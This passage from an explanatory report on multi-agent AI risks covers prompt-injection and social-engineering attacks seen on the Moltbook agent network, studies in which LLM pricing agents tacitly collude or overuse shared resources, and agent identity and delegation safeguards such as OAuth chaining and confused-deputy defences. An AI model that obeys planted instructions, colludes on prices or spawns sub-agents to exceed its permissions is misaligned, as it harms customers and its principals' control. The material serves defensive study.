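*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, covers 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 72 hours in late January 2026. The researchers counted 506 prompt injection attempts aimed at AI readers, but the report does not establish how many agents obeyed. A few accounts produced much of the activity, and one made 61% of the attempts to trigger commands on the site. Riegler, one of the researchers, says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people had instructed the most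 manipulative agents to behave that way.

Moltbook was also less of an agent society than it appeared. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz describes finding an unprotected database behind the site. The database held 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per person. People could also pose as agents when posting, so any count of agents there is unreliable.

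The same flaw exposed the agents' login tokens and private messages, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. Anyone could also edit existing posts, so checking a post before letting an agent read it would not have protected a company if somebody later changed the text. Moltbook's developers closed the holes a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted them.

A test by the security firm Zenity Labs comes closer to measuring whether agents respond. As The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* reports, the researchers posted links to a harmless page of their own. Within a week, more than 1,000 distinct agent addresses in over 70 countries had visited it. By default, agents connected to Moltbook checked the site every 30 minutes without their owners having to do anything. Following a link is much less serious than handing over a password, but the test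 shows that a stranger's post can cause agents in many organisations to act.

In Zenity's laboratory tests, agents mostly ignored crude injections and responded more to posts that read like ordinary stories. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined nine days of Moltbook and classed 31.9% of attacks as social engineering, meaning deception or persuasion, and 3.7% as prompt injection. A filter that searches for hidden commands would therefore miss many of the attacks agents encounter.

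A more dependable precaution, suggested by Reid and colleagues, is to have one agent, with no power to act, read outside content and pass on a paraphrase. The manufacturer can set this up without anyone else's cooperation. A planted instruction might still influence the paraphrase, but the agent that reads the instruction cannot send money. The paraphrase can also omit signs of forgery, as the cheaper models' summaries did in Wang and Mannby's experiment. The reading agent should therefore pass on each claim's source and date in separate fields, with a link to the original.

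### Tracing data to its origin

Security engineers track where data comes from using a general method called taint tracing. Software labels each item of data with its origin when it enters a system, and copies the label to everything derived from it. The manufacturer's payment tool could then require that a bank account number come from the company's own register of suppliers. If a message from the supplier's address gives new bank details, the purchasing agent may accept them, but the payment tool blocks the payment because they are labelled "outside message". The tool also blocks payment to a genuine new account until an employee confirms the change.

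The labels are hard to keep precise with language models because anything in an agent's input might affect its output. A cautious system therefore gives the output every label from the input. After the purchasing agent reads one web page, everything it writes carries the label "web", and a strict payment tool would block all its orders. The company can avoid this by letting the agent that reads the page return only a few fixed fields, such as a price and a date, but it then loses useful details that do not fit those fields.

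Lee and Tiwari tested a simple label that marked messages as coming from another agent rather than the user. The label alone did not stop self-copying instructions, but it worked well when combined with other defences. It works only if it changes the model's behaviour, whereas a payment tool can enforce a rule whatever the model does.

A company can use labels to trace data within its own systems, but the labels survive a handoff only if the next company's software reads them and passes them on. Reid and colleagues therefore include tracing between organisations among the controls that a shared platform must provide. A counterparty could still attach a false label, and a correctly labelled claim can still be false. In the Drift breach, the attackers' requests carried valid tokens, so their origin would have looked legitimate.

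Finding the source of a fault also does not undo its effects. *From Spark to Fire* reports that detecting a false claim did not reliably contain it unless the system isolated the claim or returned to an earlier state. A manufacturer that discovers a false stock figure can discard work that its own agents based on the figure, but not work that the freight firm's agent based on it.

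## How agents with separate goals cause collective harm

A network can cause harm even if no agent makes a mistake and no attacker interferes. Sellers' agents can keep prices high without agreeing to do so, many agents can use up a resource they all need, and agents built on the same few models can all react the same way to an event. The agents do what their principals asked, so no company has an obvious fault to repair, and some companies profit from the result.

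### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two suppliers sell the same bearings, and each has an agent that sets its price every day. If both charge a high price, each earns $15,000 a day. If one undercuts the other, it wins most customers and earns $25,000 that day. The rival then cuts its price too, and from the next day they compete and earn $10,000 each. Sellers engage in tacit collusion when they keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, typically because each expects a price cut to start a price war.

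Whether the high price can last depends on how much the sellers value future profit. The discount factor, δ, is today's value of one dollar of profit in the next period. Let D be a seller's profit from deviating (undercutting its rival), M its profit from colluding and N its profit from competing. A seller that always keeps its price high receives

M + δM + δ²M + … = M / (1 − δ)

A seller that undercuts receives D once and N in every later period, which is worth D + δN / (1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as profitable if

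M / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − M) / (D − N)

With D = 25, M = 15 and N = 10 (in thousands of dollars), the threshold is 10/15, or two thirds. If δ is 0.8, keeping prices high is worth 75 and undercutting is worth 65, so neither supplier cuts its price. If δ is 0.5, keeping prices high is worth 30 and undercutting is worth 35, so the collusion fails.

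*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this condition to a rival that notices a price cut only with probability ρ. The threshold becomes (D − M) / (D − M + ρ(M − N)), which rises to 0.8 in the example if the rival notices half of all cuts. Pricing software tends to make collusion easier in two ways. It can check rivals' prices constantly, which brings ρ close to 1. If it can also respond within an hour, profit in the next period is worth almost as much as profit now, because a period lasts only an hour.

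When the condition holds, high prices can last, but sellers may not reach them. Low prices are also stable, because a supplier that raises its price alone loses customers. Only evidence from real or simulated markets can show which outcome pricing agents tend to reach.

#### German petrol stations

The best field evidence predates language-model agents. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Because no public record shows which stations bought it, the researchers looked for stations where at least two signs of automated pricing, such as the number of price changes a day, shifted abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, so the researchers used adoption across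 each station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station adopted the pricing software. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put that rise at almost 40% in an earlier summary with the same title. Margins did not rise at stations without a local rival. This suggests that weaker competition was the cause, because software that only predicted demand better should have raised their margins too. Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise.

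The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier working paper by Assad's team estimated a 28% rise in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. The data also do not show whether local rivals bought the same software, which matters for choosing a remedy.

#### Language models as sellers

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) introduced the experimental design that most later studies follow. Two GPT-4 agents sold similar products for 300 rounds. Each saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, but could not send messages and had no information about how demand worked. Each unit cost 1 to make. In a single round, competing sellers would charge 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92.

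In both sets of instructions, the researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit. In one, they added that the agents should not take actions that "undermine profitability", and in the other, they reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Prices settled above the competitive level with both, but the profitability wording led to higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. To find out why, the researchers reset runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more, which is good evidence that concern about price wars helps keep prices up.

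The problem persisted when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more capable model, GPT-5.2, in February 2026. With the profitability wording, prices averaged 1.79. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion even between agents with only 7 billion parameters, and adding noise to the market did not reduce it. Agents can also avoid competition by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms that sold several products divided the markets between them.

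Other results are weaker. Garra (2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. With the profitability wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the other wording, the average price was below the competitive price.

The software around the model can matter as much as the instructions. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), sellers offered identical goods, so the cheaper seller took every customer. Most conventional pricing algorithms compete prices down almost to cost under these conditions. Language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round. They moved towards competitive prices when they received only a summary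 of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds. When the researchers changed these features one at a time, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects.

#### Is the collusion fragile?

Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion between agents is fragile because real sellers differ from one another. They used an open-weight DeepSeek model and ran each pairing ten times.

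| Pair of sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient agent and one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| An agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that does not | 7% |
| A language-model agent and an older learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

Differences in patience or data removed more than half of the overcharge in these runs, but less than two fifths of it in a smaller test with GPT-5-mini. In that test, prices were 57% above the competitive level when the two agents were alike, 36% when their patience differed and 42% when only one could see its rival's prices. A more capable model may therefore keep prices well above the competitive level even when sellers differ, although each GPT-5-mini figure comes from only five runs.

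Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion failed among five sellers, whose price of $1.51 was only 3% above the competitive level. But the level they used, $1.47, is the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, five competing sellers would charge about $1.31, so customers paid about 15% more than they would in a competitive market, even though prices never became stable. Similarly, in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms that chose how much to produce kept prices above the competitive level.

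All these markets are much simpler than the bearings market, where buyers negotiate and new suppliers can enter. The experiments show that language-model agents can collude without being told to, but they don't measure how often deployed agents do.

#### What an inspector would see, and what works

An inspector who examined one supplier's agent would find an instruction to maximise profit, a record of public prices and no contact with the rival. Asking the agent whether it would collude would not help much, since GPT-4's answer to Fish and colleagues was that it would not. Notes by the agent about avoiding price wars are a clue, but an honest human manager might write the same thing. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing software in simulated markets, where an inspector could cut a rival's price and see whether the agent retaliates. The findings of Bichler and colleagues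 imply that such a test has to reproduce the agent's real data and update schedule, because the same model can behave differently when these change.

The supplier has little reason to look for the problem, because high prices increase its profit even if it didn't aim for them. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that automatically improving agents' instructions for profit made their collusion more stable, and that the effect carried over to new markets. Companies can also gain from adopting these agents before any collusion starts. Over 2,000 rounds against four conventional algorithms, one type of agent that Bichler and colleagues tested earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit by undercutting its slower rivals. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that made full use of their rival's prices.

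Garra compared three remedies, using the wording that had produced the higher prices. In the table, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price on this scale | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| A warning in the instructions that somebody is monitoring the market | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages that grow with the overcharge and the chance of detection | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
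| A third seller that sets random prices around the old competitive level | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The damages worked even though the agents did not know the rule and saw only their reduced profits. Adding a third seller worked best, but that seller took customers as well as disrupting the collusion, and an authority cannot easily create a new bearings supplier. The ranking is tentative because it is based on seven runs per remedy and one model.

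Instructions can be more effective than Garra's warning. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell to 29% below the competitive level. However, the supplier would have to give up profit to add such an instruction, and outsiders could hardly check that it had done so. Enforcing damages also requires someone who can detect overcharging across the market, and competition law mostly targets agreements, which these sellers have not made.

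### Using up a shared resource

Tacit collusion harms customers because sellers hold back, whereas agents that share a limited resource can cause harm by all taking too much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, the standard test of this problem for language models. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they decide how much to catch and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

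The five agents can together catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If one agent takes an extra ton, the lake holds two tons less the next month. That agent gains a ton and, if all five share the loss equally, loses only 0.4 tons. Each agent therefore benefits from overfishing in the short run, although the group loses two tons for every extra ton caught.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in this scenario and two others, one about a pasture and one about pollution. Even the best model kept the resource going for the full 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups did worse when the agents could not talk, and better when the researchers prompted each agent to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as it planned to.

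Later tests show that greater ability does not guarantee restraint. Curvo and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 and added other models, including DeepSeek-V3. Large models could preserve the resource with or without the extra prompt, while small ones needed the prompt. In mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to fish less. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which used a different game in which players contribute to a common fund, found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 cooperated less than some conventional models. All these models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to how current agents would behave.

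Companies' agents could overuse capacity in the same way. Suppose a freight marketplace lets agents reserve truck space for free and cancel a day before departure. Each purchasing agent reserves space on three trucks to be safe and cancels two in time. The trucks look full when other companies search, and some trucks leave half empty.

Someone inspecting one agent would see three permitted bookings and two cancellations made on time. The agent's owner benefits by always having a truck, while others bear most of the cost of the empty space. An owner that told its agent to book only one truck would risk a delay and leave more space for its competitors.

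Good evidence supports quotas, though it comes from people rather than AI agents. Costello, Gaines and Lynham compared more than 11,000 fisheries in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008). Fisheries that gave each participant a guaranteed share of the total catch were about half as likely as the rest to have collapsed by 2003. Regulators had not assigned these systems at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

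The freight marketplace could limit each company to one free reservation per shipment, or charge for any beyond the first. The limit would have to apply to companies rather than agents, because otherwise a company could launch two more agents and hold three trucks again. The marketplace must therefore know which company each agent acts for. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to set a quota for everyone, and each supplier can limit only the use of its own service.

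### Reacting to the same signal in the same way

Agents can also overload a market without buying more than usual on average. Suppose 100 manufacturers' agents read a report that a steelworks may close, and each has a 10% chance of ordering extra bearings. If they decide independently, about ten will order, and the chance that 30 or more do so is far below one in a million. If they all run on the same model and respond identically, there is a 10% chance that all 100 order at once, though the average is still ten. An inspector who tested agents one at a time would find the same 10% in both cases and could not tell which market was at risk.

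The first orders can then set off a feedback loop. Stocks fall and the price rises. The agents take the higher price as further evidence of a shortage and order more, which raises the price again. Soon there is a real shortage, even if the steelworks never closes. A manufacturer whose agent orders early may gain by securing its bearings at the old price, so its managers could reasonably regard the agent as a success.

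Hammond and colleagues count feedback loops and similarity between agents among the sources of multi-agent risk. Either can occur without the other, and the most famous crash in automated trading is much better evidence for the danger of feedback loops than for the danger of identical agents.

#### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon after. In a joint report that September, the two federal market regulators attributed a central role to an automated program selling about $4.1 billion of share-index futures, contracts tied to the level of the market. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders' programs bought some of these contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This increased the volume, so the selling program sold faster.

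The causes remain disputed. The exchange that ran the futures market denied that the selling program was to blame. US prosecutors later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that the most active high-speed traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell, so somebody inspecting one of their programs that afternoon would have seen it behave much as it had on previous days.

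An automatic pause stopped futures trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. This suggests that even a short delay can break a feedback loop, but one event cannot show what would have happened without the pause. A delay also harms a manufacturer that urgently needs parts.

#### A simulated market for agents

Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace (2025) to study markets in which agents represent both customers and businesses. In experiments with 100 customers and 300 businesses, the customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a builder, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and chose an offer. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search gave them the right businesses, but did much worse as the number of options grew.

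All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. An inspector watching one customer's agent would see it quickly accept a reasonable offer, which may be what its owner wants. Across the market, however, this habit favours faster businesses over better ones. A bearings supplier that checks its stock before it quotes could lose orders to one that does not, and might eventually stop checking.

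A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by collecting offers for ten minutes and then showing them all together. This delay is promising because most purchases can wait that long. The agents might still favour the offer at the top of the list, so the marketplace should also shuffle the order for each buyer.

#### Does diversity help?

Having companies use different models does not guarantee that their agents will behave differently. The Microsoft experiments found the same bias in models from several developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. As models improve, switching vendor may therefore provide less protection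 against correlated action.

The pricing experiments also only partly support the idea that diversity among agents prevents collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a language model with a different kind of learning algorithm prevented stable collusion, but pairing a large model with a small one did not. Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents different instructions, and both still charged more than the competitive price. Differences in what agents know and how they learn seem to matter more than differences in model size or in the wording of instructions.

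Reliance on one supplier has already affected prices in a real market. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examined large batteries that sell electricity, many of which use bidding software from Tesla or Fluence. When one provider's software ran more than about 30% of the batteries close to setting the price, it bid for each of those batteries as though the others' profits also counted. The estimated weight on the other batteries' profits was at least 0.75, where 0 would mean that each battery's bids served only its owner. The study found no such effect below that share. About 83% of the benefit to other batteries went to batteries with different owners.

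The bidding software in that study did not use language-model agents, so the 30% threshold may not apply to purchasing or sales agents. But the study shows that counting owners can overstate competition. A bearings marketplace with ten independent suppliers would look competitive even if eight of them rented the same pricing agent. The marketplace's operator could detect this by asking suppliers which models and pricing services they use. This would reveal less about each supplier's strategy than asking for the instructions it gives its agent.

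## Establishing who an agent acts for and what it may commit to

A supplier, like a marketplace that sets quotas, needs to know which company an agent acts for. Suppose an unfamiliar agent orders 2,000 bearings in a manufacturer's name. It may be the manufacturer's authorised purchasing agent, an impostor, or a purchasing agent whose manager withdrew its authority an hour ago. The supplier needs to answer four questions before shipping.

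| Question | Evidence that could answer it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Which agent is this?** | An identifier backed by a cryptographic key | Two copies of an agent share one identifier, and an attacker controls one of them |
| **Who answers for it?** | A link to a person or company that somebody has checked | The agent logs in through an account that several departments share |
| **What may it do?** | A permission that names actions and limits | The agent may request quotes but places an order |
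| **Does the permission still hold?** | A fresh check with whoever granted it | The manager has since lowered the limit |

Which software sent a request, whether it has authority to act, and who granted that authority are separate questions. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. A supplier can also confirm that an agent has authority to buy without learning which employee granted that authority.

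### Linking an agent to someone accountable

Chan and colleagues define identity binding as verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Vehicle registration does this for cars and their drivers. The link need not be public. An intermediary could hold the manufacturer's name and release it only in a dispute, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. An agent may also need links to several parties, such as its user, the user's employer and an insurer that has accepted part of the risk.

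Certification covers claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. Someone must issue each claim, others must be able to verify it, and the issuer must be able to withdraw it. Some claims are impossible to verify, such as a promise that an agent will never break a rule. Other claims go out of date when the agent gains a new tool.

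A certificate is also reliable only if the certifier checks what it certifies. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not examine them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Untrustworthy sites may have had the most to gain from a certificate that was easy to get.

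An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can include its certificates and a link to its principal. If the purchasing agent launches three sub-agents, their IDs could show that they belong to the same job. Existing login credentials serve some of these purposes, but only at the service that issued them, so the freight firm can't use a login for the supplier's website to identify the agent. Developers have not always been clear about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan reports that participants were still discussing the distinction at the latest meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

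### How a signed token carries permission

A company can give its agent permission with a token, a short digital record that the agent presents with its requests. OAuth is a widely used family of standards for issuing tokens. The company's authorisation server signs each token, so anyone with the server's public key can check where it came from. If the agent changed an amount in the token from $10,000 to $20,000, the signature would no longer match.

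A token for the bearings order might contain these fields.

| Field | Example | What the supplier checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Issuer** | The manufacturer's authorisation server | Whether it trusts this server's key |
| **Subject** | The manufacturer's purchasing manager | Whose authority the agent is using |
| **Actor** | The purchasing agent | Which agent is using it |
| **Audience** | The supplier's authorisation server | Whether the token is meant for the supplier |
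| **Scope** | Order bearings, up to $10,000 | Whether the order fits |
| **Expiry** | 10:15 today | Whether the token is still valid |

The supplier's order system will normally accept only tokens from the supplier's own server, so the agent has to exchange one token for another. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure. The purchasing agent asks the manufacturer's server for a signed token addressed to the supplier's server. The supplier's server checks the signature and issues a second token for the order system, and the agent attaches this second token to its order. In the specification's example, the first token expires after 60 seconds, which leaves a thief little time to use it. The specification also recommends addressing the first token to a single server, so that the supplier cannot use it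 to impersonate the manufacturer to the freight firm.

The procedure works only if the supplier's server already trusts the manufacturer's, typically because the two companies have exchanged public keys. A marketplace can arrange this for its members. In an open setting, a valid signature from an unknown company proves only that somebody with that company's key signed the message.

### What happens over two handoffs

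A delegation chain is the sequence through which authority passes from a principal to an agent and on to further agents or tools. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent contacts the sales agent, which queries the supplier's stock server. After these two handoffs, the stock server may be unable to identify who made the original request. In *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, Trent (2026) compares the ways a gateway can pass on the caller's identity.

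| Method | What the stock server sees | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the gateway's or agent's own token | Only the gateway or the sales agent | It cannot apply different rules to different customers |
| Forward the caller's token unchanged | A token meant for another system | Whoever receives the token may be able to reuse it |
| Add the caller's name to the message | The name, as the gateway reports it | The server may be unable to verify the name |
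| Exchange the token for one that names only the caller | The manufacturer | The sales agent's part disappears from the record |
| Exchange the token for one that names both | The manufacturer, acting through the sales agent | Every system in the chain has to support it |

Trent recommends naming both parties, because an investigator will want to know who acted and on whose authority. Some companies use the agent's own token despite its weaknesses, probably because it is easier to set up.

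Even a token that names both parties may not preserve the whole chain across companies. In the procedure Schwenkschuster and colleagues describe, an authorisation server may add, remove or change details before it passes them on. Companies have good reasons to remove some. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes a proposal in which a company's server strips out internal information that a partner doesn't need. But a steelworks at the end of the chain then has to trust every server before it. At a working-group meeting in June 2026, George Fletcher, who works on delegation standards, argued that the subject and actor fields were too limited to represent agents, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026).

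### The confused deputy

An agent with broad rights becomes a confused deputy when someone with fewer rights gets it to use its rights for them. Suppose the supplier's sales agent can read every customer's invoices, while each customer may see only its own. A rival pump maker's agent writes that it is preparing a price review and needs the manufacturer's last three invoices. The sales agent requests them with its own rights, so the invoice database allows the request, and the sales agent sends the invoices to the rival's agent.

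This problem is older than language models, but Reid and colleagues consider agents built on them particularly susceptible, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt. The remedy is for the database to allow only actions that both the requester and the deputy may take. The sales agent may read everyone's invoices, but the rival may read only its own, so the database should return only those when the rival asks through the agent.

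The same principle applies along a delegation chain. Each agent should pass on only the part of its authority that the next step needs, so that permissions narrow with each delegation.

| From | To | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | Purchasing agent | Order parts from approved suppliers this month, up to $20,000 per order |
| Purchasing agent | Ordering sub-agent | Order 2,000 bearings from one supplier today, up to $10,000 |
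| Ordering sub-agent | Payment tool | Pay one invoice for $9,400 within ten minutes |

Someone who stole the last permission could at most pay a genuine invoice. Someone who took over the purchasing agent could still place bad orders of up to $20,000 with approved suppliers, so narrowing permissions limits the damage but does not prevent it. An agent might also get around its limits by launching a sub-agent with rights it lacks, so the platform has to cap each sub-agent's rights at those of the agent that launched it.

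Narrow permissions slow agents down, because an agent has to ask for further permission when an unexpected need arises. If this happens often, managers may start granting broad permissions to avoid the interruptions.

### When a spending limit changes during a negotiation

Permissions can also change after an agent has checked them. In the server purchase that Reid and colleagues describe, the buyer cut its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through. Suppose the agent read the limit on Monday, the manager changed it on Tuesday, and on Thursday the agent agreed to pay $16,000 because it was still using Monday's limit. The agent had a real identity and a real principal, but nobody had checked whether its permission was still valid.

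The easiest remedy is to check the limit again immediately before committing. Reid and colleagues recommend a fresh check at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a handoff. On Thursday, this check would have compared the $16,000 deal with the $10,000 limit and blocked it. The buyer can add the check without the seller's help, although the limit could still change between the check and the acceptance.

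Short-lived tokens reduce the same risk. A one-hour token can keep an outdated limit in use for an hour at most, rather than from Monday to Thursday as a week-long token could. However, the agent has to request new tokens constantly, and all purchases stop if the authorisation server fails. Systems can also announce changes as they happen. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), from the OpenID Foundation, lets them notify one another when a credential changes or somebody ends a session, so they can cut off access before a token expires. This helps only if the other company's system receives the message and acts on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* recommends that permissions also change according to how an agent behaves.

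The seller could check the buyer's agent's authority itself if the agent presented a signed spending limit. But a seller that knows the limit is $10,000 has little reason to offer a price of $8,000. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic claims that confirm a fact without revealing the details behind it. The buyer's agent could use one to show that it is authorised to pay the agreed price, while keeping its limit secret.

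#### Confirming the terms and waiting

Two further safeguards need the seller's cooperation or a marketplace's rules. In the first, both agents issue a structured statement of the terms before the deal becomes binding. It would list the quantity, the $16,000 price and the delivery date, and would also help the companies find out whether they mean the same thing by "delivery". The statement prevents the overspend only if a manager, or software with the current limit, checks it.

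The other safeguard is a clearance period, a fixed time in which either side can cancel. If the marketplace imposed a 24-hour period, the buyer could withdraw on Friday morning. But until the period ends, the seller has to hold the hardware without knowing whether it has a sale. Agents could also abuse the period by placing several orders and cancelling all but one, as in the freight marketplace, so the marketplace may need to charge a fee for repeated cancellations.

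A payment service could require human approval for large payments. DeCock describes an early proposal for this, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge. If an agent requests a payment of $16,000, for example, the payment service refuses and returns a signed description of what needs approval. The authorisation server shows this description to the right person and, if they agree, issues a token for that payment alone. Because the payment service writes the description, the agent cannot misrepresent the payment to the person approving it.

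### Why one firm cannot undo a shared commitment

Once the deal is final, the buyer can delete the order from its own records but not from the seller's. If the buyer could reverse both records, sellers could no longer rely on any order and would stop reserving stock. So the two companies have to agree beforehand on when a deal can be undone and who decides. Whether the original deal is legally binding is a separate matter.

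Chan and colleagues use the term "rollback infrastructure" for systems that void or undo an agent's actions. Banks already void fraudulent payments. Two companies could similarly agree that a marketplace will reverse a sale if an independent party finds that one agent manipulated the other. Sellers may resist, because frequent reversals make demand harder to predict. Easy reversals also create moral hazard, since a buyer that can always get its money back has less reason to supervise its agent. A deductible would leave the buyer with part of the cost, such as $1,600 on a $16,000 purchase at a 10% rate. Some actions, such as disclosing a trade secret, cannot be reversed.

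Commitment devices have the opposite purpose, which is to make a promise hard to break.

- **Escrow:** The buyer pays a third party, which releases the money when the goods arrive. Neither side then has to trust the other to perform first.
- **Assurance contract:** Each promise binds only if enough others join. Three small manufacturers could each commit to buying bearings on condition that together they reach the supplier's minimum order.
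- **Smart contract:** A program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, transfers money when set conditions are met. It can check whether a payment arrived, but it needs a trusted outside source to learn whether the bearings are sound.

Commitment devices bind a party to its mistakes as firmly as to its good decisions. An escrow service that took the money on Thursday would have tied up $16,000 that the manager never meant to spend. A marketplace that offers both a clearance period and commitment devices should therefore let the clearance period end before a device takes effect.

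### Where the standards stand

Several groups are writing standards for these tasks, and they address different questions.

| Work | What it helps to establish | Status | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OAuth identity chaining** | What an agent may do at another company | Approved by the IETF; awaiting final editing | Developers can build it from existing OAuth features |
| **WIMSE** | Which running program is making a request | IETF working-group drafts | No reliable count |
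| **Web Bot Auth** | Which agent is visiting a website | IETF working-group draft of September 2026 | The most downloaded of the agent identity projects |
| **NIST's agent identity work** | How companies can apply existing standards to agents | Concept paper of February 2026 | None yet, as it sets no requirements |
| **Personal Agent Protocol** | Which user an agent serves and what that user allows | Version 0.1 | Meta is developing it with partners that include Shopify and Walmart |
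| **Payment-network schemes** | Whether a cardholder authorised an agent to buy | Commercial products | Live for some cardholders |

WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) gives each workload, or running program, an identifier and a key to prove it. According to IETF notes from July 2026, Brian Campbell, who works on both the WIMSE and OAuth standards, thought WIMSE belonged inside a trust domain (the systems under one authority) and OAuth outside it. Under this division, the manufacturer would use WIMSE to tell its own agents apart and OAuth to deal with the supplier. The WIMSE group hoped to finish its draft on credentials before November.

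Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign each request it sends to a website. The request includes a web address where the agent publishes its public keys, and the website fetches the key to check the signature. The two sides need no earlier relationship. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) treat the address rather than the key as the identifier, so an agent can replace an old key and remain recognisable. Their protocol deliberately does not cover authorisation or delegation.

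In the Personal Agent Protocol, the user signs in on the company's own page and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes, or both. The agent then has access until the user or the company revokes it, according to the protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*. If the company allows it, the agent can instead sign in with the user's password, which is more convenient but gives the company weaker evidence of what the user agreed to.

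Payment schemes are further ahead in use. Mastercard's Agent Pay works in Australia with Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards, and Reid and colleagues report that Visa and Stripe launched equivalent systems over the same period. Payments are an easier case because card networks already have common rules and dispute procedures. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) considers the early schemes promising but doubts whether the approach will transfer to areas such as housing and health.

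#### Extend OAuth or replace it?

Standards developers disagree about whether existing systems are good enough for agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) argues for applying OAuth and WIMSE to agents instead of inventing new protocols. Employees of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta helped write the draft, but it is informational and would not oblige anyone to follow it. At the June meeting, Dick Hardt said that OAuth lacked the right foundation for agents. His alternative, AAuth, had three deployments at the time. Kasselman suggested that both sides could be right on different timescales, because companies need workable fixes now and replacing the infrastructure could take almost a decade.

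The number of proposals slows the work. Fletcher had counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, more than he could read, and another participant complained that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem. In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, Edwards (2026) compared public adoption data in November and found identity and delegation less settled than communication or access to tools. Edwards runs two identity companies, so he has an interest in the question staying open, but the minutes support his conclusion. For now, a manufacturer can reasonably build on OAuth and expect to replace some parts.

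### Objections to identifying agents

#### Privacy

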